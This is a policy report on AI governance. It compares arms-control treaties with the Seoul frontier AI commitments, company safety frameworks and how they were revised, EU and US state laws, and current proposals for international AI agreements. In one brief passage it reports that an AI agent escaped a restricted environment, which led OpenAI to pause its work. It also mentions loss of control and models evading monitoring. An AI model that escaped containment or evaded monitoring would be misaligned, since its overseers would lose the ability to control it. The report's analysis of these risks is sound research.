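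A treaty between two heavily armed rivals may not need a clause on penalties. If Moscow had secretly kept its missiles, Washington could have rebuilt its own, and both governments knew it. The same kind of threat holds the tariff agreement together in the 1996 model. It deters cheating only if the other side finds out in time, so the deeper treaties needed better verification, and they had it. SALT relied on satellites, while every large cut from 1987 to 1991 came with inspectors. (The order of cause and effect is uncertain, because the improvement in relations that made inspections acceptable also made the cuts acceptable.)

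The two bans allow a rough comparison. The Soviet Union broke the biological convention on a huge scale, whereas Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the chemical convention and destroyed them under inspection by 2017. The political change between 1972 and 1997 explains much of the difference. Russia also seems to have kept some capacity, since Britain found that Russian operatives had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

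Verification has limits if violations bring no response, as Fred Iklé, an American strategist whom Downs and colleagues cite, argued in the 1961 article "After Detection—What?" Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year. After the threat receded, its air force used chemical weapons again. OPCW investigators identified those responsible for several attacks, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's vote. Russia had used its Security Council veto to block stronger action.

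The 1996 claim is right about Syria and the interwar navies, but it covers the superpower treaties only if enforcement is defined broadly. Two rivals that can see each other's weapons can enforce a deep agreement themselves, because each can rebuild its own if the other cheats. In a treaty with 190 members, most have no weapons to rebuild, so they depend on trade restrictions or a few powerful states for enforcement.

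### The decision on autonomous weapons

Governments are now trying to add rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, to an existing broad treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a framework convention with five protocols, each on a different category of weapon. States can join the convention without accepting every protocol. One protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had adopted them. Few generals had anything to give up, which made the ban easier to agree on.

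In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to write a sixth protocol. Later that month the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol due in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A few days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

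The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a majority could not settle the matter. On 21 November they gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until it is drafted. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty.

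The experts may still write demanding rules, since they can draft before countries have to decide what the text will bind them to do. But the countries that resisted a binding mandate in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028, when more of these weapons will probably be in service and harder to give up. Verification would also be difficult. An inspector can count the drones in a warehouse, but the only difference between one that waits for a human order and one that doesn't may be a software update.

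The 98 states could write a stricter treaty of their own. Governments did this for mines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only a weak protocol on them, and again for cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

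## What happened to the Seoul commitments as the list of signatories grew?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have gained four signatories since the British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, but nobody has strengthened the text. Each signatory is a company that writes its own safety policy and can change it at any time. The depth of the commitments therefore depends on those policies and, more recently, on laws that require companies to have them.

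### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments in full. The companies promise to manage the risks of their frontier AI effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open about how they do it. Frontier AI means general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

Most of the duties come under the first outcome. Each company has to assess a model's risks before releasing it and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. It has to explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't reduce the risk enough. Each company also promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework showing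 how it would do all this.

The promise not to develop a model could require a company to abandon a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the promise look very deep. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". It is as if the states on the polluted sea agreed to stop all discharges once the water became intolerably dirty, and each state decided what counts as intolerable. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The text provides no inspector, penalty or procedure for amendment.

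### The White House pledges

The American government had tried something similar in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary pledges to the White House. They promised, for example, to have testers try to make their models do dangerous things and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

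Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had done what they promised. The first seven companies met 69.0 percent of the criteria on average, the September group met 44.6 percent, and Apple met 13.3 percent. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the pledges. If so, the keenest companies joined first, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect, and we can learn little from the high scores about what the pledges changed. The scores may also miss work that companies did in private, since nobody monitored the pledges.

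The White House broadened the companies' pledges rather than weakening them when a second group joined. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it would not have applied to a company that was behind the leaders. The new version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Nine of the sixteen companies at Seoul had already made these pledges. The Seoul text repeats all eight, slightly reworded, as current best practices, and adds the thresholds, the safety framework and the promise not to develop or deploy. Governments deepened the pledges by writing a new text and inviting a different group to sign it, including companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. They did not have to persuade Adobe or Palantir, which had signed the earlier pledges, to accept the new duties.

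### Who joined, and on what terms

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the original signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, Britain added the chip designer NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only this change, and the list was unchanged in June 2026.

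The newcomers appear to have faced no conditions beyond agreeing to the existing text, which has no clause about joining. The British government may have vetted them privately, but it did not answer MLex's questions. It could have required each newcomer to publish a safety framework first. Magic already had one, and NVIDIA had published one by March 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI still had none in December 2025, so that condition would have kept them out. The European Community and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, both set conditions for newcomers.

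The number of signatories is only a rough measure of breadth. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed nine leading developers. Seven had signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that 17 Chinese developers had made similar domestic pledges.

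Some signatories matter little for severe risks. Inflection AI had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. A company with no frontier model gives up nothing by promising not to release a dangerous one, much as most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty renounced nuclear weapons they had no prospect of building.

### How far the companies departed from earlier practice

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to check, because a company has either done it or not. The dates below come mainly from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and lists kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

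| First published framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Naver; Magic (July, seven months before it signed) |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

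*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on the three earliest frameworks, so those frameworks can't be an effect of Seoul. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for these companies the duty to publish a framework had almost no depth because they already had one. METR doesn't count IBM's or Samsung's document as a framework for severe risks, because IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

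That leaves nine companies that wrote a framework after the summit. Some might have done so anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic in writing frameworks without any international pledge, and Magic published its framework before signing. The European Union had also passed an AI law that would soon require developers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks.

The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments nevertheless made a difference. Several companies published frameworks around the Paris deadline, including Cohere and xAI in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. If companies had been moving at their own pace, a few more would probably have published in those nine months. The deadline seems to have hurried the companies that were willing to write a framework, but it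 put no lasting pressure on the rest. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published frameworks in July 2026.

The frameworks also vary in how much of the Seoul text they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of the twelve include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all three. So only six of the twenty signatories had published a framework with all the main elements they had promised, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

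Even a framework with every element may commit the company to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could promise much more by adopting what others already promise. A low score is not a breach of the Seoul commitments, which don't require companies to meet the standards of those industries. But many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and an outsider can't tell whether a company has kept such a promise.

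A company can also do more in private than it promises in public. These comparisons mostly measure the depth of written commitments, and the effect on how companies test and release their models is much harder to see. Anthropic (2026) reports that its framework led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it began using them in May 2025. That framework came before Seoul, so the example is evidence that written thresholds can change what a company does, but it doesn't show that the international commitments did.

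### How companies revised their frameworks

xAI loosened its framework within six months. The February 2025 version promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but the August version promised only that xAI might give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Similarly, xAI had said it would notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers, and later said it "may" do so.

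Google DeepMind's third version, also from 2025, was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and said more about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. But it replaced some precise thresholds with vaguer ones. The previous version gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new one refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The new version also allows the company to consider how much risk its model adds beyond that from models competitors have already released. Stelling and her co-authors found no clear justification for either company's changes.

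Anthropic made the best-known revision in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

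Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The commitment also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision, but came to think an honest weaker promise was better than one the company would not keep. They also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

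In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and has promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards at a similar cost. According to the log it has kept since 2023, Anthropic tightened its commitments again in April 2026 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, order outside reviews of those reports.

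By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is hard to tell whether any of them broke the Seoul commitments. Under the text, a company's approach "may evolve" if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. It is unclear whether this permission covers the promise not to develop or deploy a model, and nobody has the authority to decide. The written commitments are as deep as they were in 2024, but the policies meant to carry them out have become shallower in some respects.

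### Do models of states apply to companies?

The gradual-admission model with 31 states predicts that an agreement open to all will settle near what the middle member wants. The Seoul text instead drew on the three companies that had already gone furthest. Less committed companies could accept it because they would decide what it required of them by setting their own thresholds. The model also predicts that admitting reluctant members early will keep an agreement shallow. MiniMax and 01.AI could not have this effect, because the signatories never vote and have no common level to lower.

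But without a vote, a deep agreement also loses the protection it has in the model. A Seoul signatory that wants to do less only has to edit its own framework. Preferences also don't seem to be rising as the model assumes. Anthropic describes governments putting more weight on competitiveness and growth. If preferences fall and each member can weaken its commitments on its own, the order in which members joined offers little protection.

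Gilligan's model, in which each member has its own limit, fits the form of the commitments better. It predicts that a reluctant newcomer won't force the others to do less, and nothing suggests that the four additions in 2025 led any other company to weaken its framework. The model also predicts that the others will do more, but there is no sign that the Seoul companies did. In the model, states accept limits in exchange for limits on other states. The Seoul companies made no such exchange, so Anthropic's promise to pause did not get it a similar promise from xAI.

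Several companies now want that kind of exchange. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries stop at the same time under identical terms that others can verify. This is close to Gilligan's unanimity rule and has the same weakness, because one company that prefers to continue can prevent everyone else from stopping.

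Competition between AI companies also differs from pollution in that one company's safeguards can achieve almost nothing if another's are lax. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and a terrorist will use whichever is easier to misuse. In a given year, a model with strict safeguards has a 1 percent chance of giving the terrorist decisive help, and a model with lax safeguards has a 10 percent chance. If both companies are strict and one becomes lax, the danger rises from 1 to 10 percent. But if the other company is already lax, the danger is about 10 percent whatever the first one does, even though its safeguards cost money.

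Keeping a tonne of phosphorus out of the polluted sea does the same good however much the neighbours discharge. But a deep commitment among a few companies may do little to prevent misuse until the last capable competitor adopts it too. This helps explain why companies tie their promises to what competitors do, and why one company's retreat can spread. Competitors' behaviour matters less for the danger that a company loses control of its own model, since that company's precautions reduce the danger even if others take none.

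### Pledges and groups beyond Seoul

Some supporters saw the Seoul commitments as a first step. In the British government's announcement, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Later summits have not taken the next step. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading developers and several Indian companies made new voluntary pledges to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models better in different languages. These pledges apply only to the companies that made them and carry no penalty. They cover additional subjects but do not strengthen the Seoul commitments on thresholds or frameworks.

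A smaller group has gone further on sharing information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about security flaws, attacks and dangerous new capabilities. Membership therefore brings a benefit that non-members can be denied, which the Seoul commitments lack. It is uncertain how deep the cooperation goes, because the forum says that members have shared such information but not which companies did so or what they shared.

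### The European code

The European Union has done the most to make safety frameworks binding. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU and places the strictest duties on the few whose models pose what the law calls systemic risks. Companies can show they comply by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

The code's safety chapter, like the Seoul commitments, is built around a safety framework, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* observes that an early draft already required essentially the same elements. The final code is more demanding. Companies must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also say who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning,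 monitoring and checking risks, whereas the Seoul text asks them only to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to divide these responsibilities.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists nine of the twenty Seoul signatories as signatories of the code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused because it thought the code would restrict innovation, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, as Kroet (2025) reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul, must also comply if they offer their models in the EU. The desire for access to a large market can therefore lead companies to accept binding rules even when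 they have joined no voluntary list, much as it led reluctant states to join the European Community.

The code may also make some compliance invisible to the public. It requires companies to give their framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, whereas the Seoul commitments called for companies to publish it. Mistral, for example, may have given the office a framework without publishing it.

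Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. It is too early to know whether the office will impose heavy penalties. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office still depends partly on companies' own definitions of what is safe and when they have tested enough. The code has reduced but not ended the companies' freedom to define their own duties, which was the main weakness at Seoul.

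### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not they signed at Seoul. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and her co-authors note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

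Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. California can enforce a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test much more easily than a promise to take appropriate measures. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for its legal duties, separate from its voluntary policy, which has more ambitious goals. The fine is also small for companies of this size, so the law may do more by forcing them to publish than by threatening to fine them.

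California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, regardless of what they have promised. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, allows only 72 hours, and both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Seoul text does not require companies to report incidents, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that none of its written policies required it to notify any outside body.

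The European and American laws draw more on the companies' frameworks than on the Seoul text. Anthropic wrote the first framework, two competitors followed, the Seoul commitments encouraged others to do the same, and legislators then made versions of the practice compulsory. The Tokyo codes on trade similarly began as optional and later became binding on every WTO member. The spread of frameworks after Seoul probably made the laws easier to pass, because several companies could no longer argue that writing one was impractical. But the laws came as the leading developers were weakening their promises to pause, and neither the EU code nor California's law has restored those promises.

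## In what order would current proposals for AI agreements add depth and members?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023. The summit declarations have gained signatories, but their commitments are about as modest as they were at the start. Most current proposals would therefore begin with a few powerful countries or with the companies that build the models.

### What governments have signed

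| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study severe risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Prepare proposals on risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | General principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation, much of it on access to AI |

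The ministers at Seoul came closest to a real commitment. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign. That looks like a small trade-off between breadth and depth. But one missing signature is weak evidence, because preparing proposals would have required very little of China.

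The Paris declaration was weaker, with no thresholds, and both Britain and the United States declined to sign it. Britain declined partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security. The United States wanted a text that did less, and its vice-president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which was broader still and whose initiatives were voluntary.

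Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, hoped that governments would use later summits to make their agreements on thresholds more explicit and perhaps turn them into common standards. Instead, they widened the summits' scope to subjects such as jobs, energy and access for poorer countries. Members of the ozone treaties moved from a promise of research to binding cuts in two and a half years, about the time between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits.

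At Seoul, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed to link the institutes that test advanced AI for their governments. The network first met that November in San Francisco, without China. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dropped the word "safety" but describes the work fairly well. Agreeing on how to test a model is mostly a coordination game, like choosing a radio channel for distress calls, so success in testing wouldn't show that the same governments could agree to stop a model's release.

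The one binding treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan have signed it. Members must ensure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each member can choose how to deal with private companies, and national security is exempt. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. It still lacked these a year after it opened. Even in force, it would do little about the risks discussed at Bletchley, because it sets no limits on what companies may train.

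### Where the proposals would start

| Proposal | First members | First duty | Verification | Why others would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese halt | United States and China | Stop the largest training runs | Chip tracking, inspections and intelligence | Shared computing power, or sanctions |
| Coalition of democracies | United States and allies | Test powerful models before release | Independent assessors | Access to advanced chips |
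| US-Chinese risk reduction | United States and China | Keep models from terrorists, report incidents | Mostly self-reporting | Warning of dangers they share |
| Belfield's four institutions | United States and allies | Notify governments of the largest training runs | Chip registry and usage reports, later inspections | Access to advanced chips |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Leading AI companies | Stay below a common limit | Not specified | Their competitors would be bound too |

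### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The deepest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China found a coalition and govern it through an executive council.

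Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train new ones at anything near the present scale.

Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so members would verify the ban by tracking them. They would find existing chips, move them to monitored sites and register new ones as factories produce them. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also check independently, because neither government would trust the other's word.

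A fixed limit would weaken as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose they need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. After three years, a company could train the equivalent of GPT-4 with about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is within the limit. The draft would therefore ban some research too. It would also let a technical body change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days unless the council objects.

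Scher and colleagues want few governments on the council so that its members can change the rules quickly. A small council would also protect the limit, because newcomers would not gain enough votes to weaken it. Late admission protected the 27 percent cut in roughly the same way in the example with 31 states. But if the council had only two members, either could presumably block a stricter limit.

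In a companion proposal, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how the founders would deal with countries that stay out. Members would share supervised computing power with countries that join, and richer members would help pay poorer ones' costs. All members would deny chips to outsiders and ban imports of their AI services, a harsher version of the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

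The companion proposal cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for dealing with such countries, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The MIRI Technical Governance Team believes that a single project that goes too far could nullify every member's restraint, so this coalition would need a much better record than the non-proliferation regime has. Its one advantage is that the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones. A country with none of these companies would find it very hard to replace them.

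Scher and colleagues recommend that the founders reach this depth gradually, starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing verification and adding commitments. The United States and China would therefore begin with a fairly shallow agreement between themselves, deepen it, and use it to bring in everyone else. The hardest part of the plan is persuading the two governments to begin, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

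### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access to them. Each government would have independent assessors test the most powerful models and could keep a model off the market if it posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

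Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes the testing but objects to the closed membership. A biological weapon designed with the help of a Chinese model would threaten people in democracies too, and a coalition without China would have no right to inspect the laboratory that trained the model. He also argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules they did not help write. He would start with a UN General Assembly process on how to verify AI commitments, and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards.

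The point about inspection is the stronger one. Countries have often accepted rules they did not write when they wanted what the members had, as Britain did when it joined the European Community. But the coalition could not find out what Chinese companies were training by inspecting allied laboratories. A UN process might not produce an agreement on inspections either, as Ryan partly acknowledges by recalling that talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001. He proposes starting to design verification early, which governments could do before choosing between the coalition and the UN.

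Amodei seems to accept that some commitments need China. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. These positions are compatible because democracies can usefully test their own companies' models without China, but a freeze limited to democracies would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

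### Risk reduction between rivals

Some proposals would start with the few dangers that both Washington and Beijing want to avoid. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), identifies four: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. It proposes common definitions, testing before release, and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours. These measures would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, which is at least a hundred times MIRI's limit. Companies could still train such models.

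The US and Chinese governments have taken small steps in this direction. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Each government wants this whatever the other does, so the protocol could work without much verification.

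Incident reports are harder to share because they can reveal weaknesses to rivals. If thieves copied an American company's model on a Monday, a 72-hour reporting rule would mean that Chinese officials knew by Thursday and could prepare for attacks. But they would also learn that a stolen copy existed and that the company's security was poor, and they might try to obtain the model themselves. Governments are therefore likely to report accidents that others can learn from and withhold those that expose a weakness. Other countries could easily adopt the same definitions and deadlines, so this kind of agreement could become broad quickly without becoming deep.

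The GCSP article argues that states almost always start with practical risk reduction for a new technology, rather than a comprehensive regime. That is too strong, since the biological and chemical weapons conventions both began with total bans. The claim better fits the US-Soviet strategic treaties, which started with a freeze that required neither side to give up much and took fifteen years to reach on-site inspections.

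### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield would build several arrangements in parallel, each supporting the others. Governments would first regulate their own companies. They would start by requiring notice of any training run above about 10²⁶ operations, and might eventually have the power to refuse permission. An international agency would harmonise these rules and check that members apply them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that passed the agency's checks. The United States and its allies could also pool their largest training runs in a joint public-private project.

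The agency would grow out of the network of institutes, and its first checks would be simple, such as confirming that companies had published what they promised. Later it might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run would answer late, so inspectors could detect the run without seeing what the chip was computing. The most advanced AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 chips, so a registry of them would affect almost no buyers of electronics.

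Belfield thinks the agency would probably leave out China because of the wider rivalry, China's objections to existing export controls, and Western fears of espionage. The chips agreement needs only the countries that dominate production: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It is the clearest case of starting deep among a few, with terms for accession and a benefit that members can withhold.

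Its weakness is that the members must want to use chips for this purpose. Belfield expected American export controls to last for the foreseeable future, and thought allies could later offer access in return for safety checks. In December 2025, however, President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA export a much better chip to China in return for a share of the revenue rather than oversight of Chinese training runs, and Washington can only trade that access once.

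### What the companies propose

OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on limits directly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that companies need common rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it lost ground in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment.

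They suggest measuring a model's capability by its perplexity after the first stage of training, which shows how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure about a week earlier. He expects new and transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7.

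That range is very narrow for a measure that depends on how a company divides up text. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total error of 700. If one company splits the page into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250, the first reports an error of 0.70 per piece and the second 0.56. The first model would have just reached the range, and the second would be far past it. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI. Companies could correct for this by measuring error per letter on an agreed set of texts.

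Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised other problems on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on common measures, but he thinks measuring how well models predict text misses too much. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on prediction would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Kaplan also thinks companies could worsen their prediction scores with almost no loss of ability, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers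 riskier.

He would also track a model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. One alternative is to limit the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and companies use much of the rest to serve customers. Auditors would check the companies' records of what each chip did. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

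Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The Seoul commitments had the same gaps. Six American companies have since accepted outside checks in the White House accord of 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

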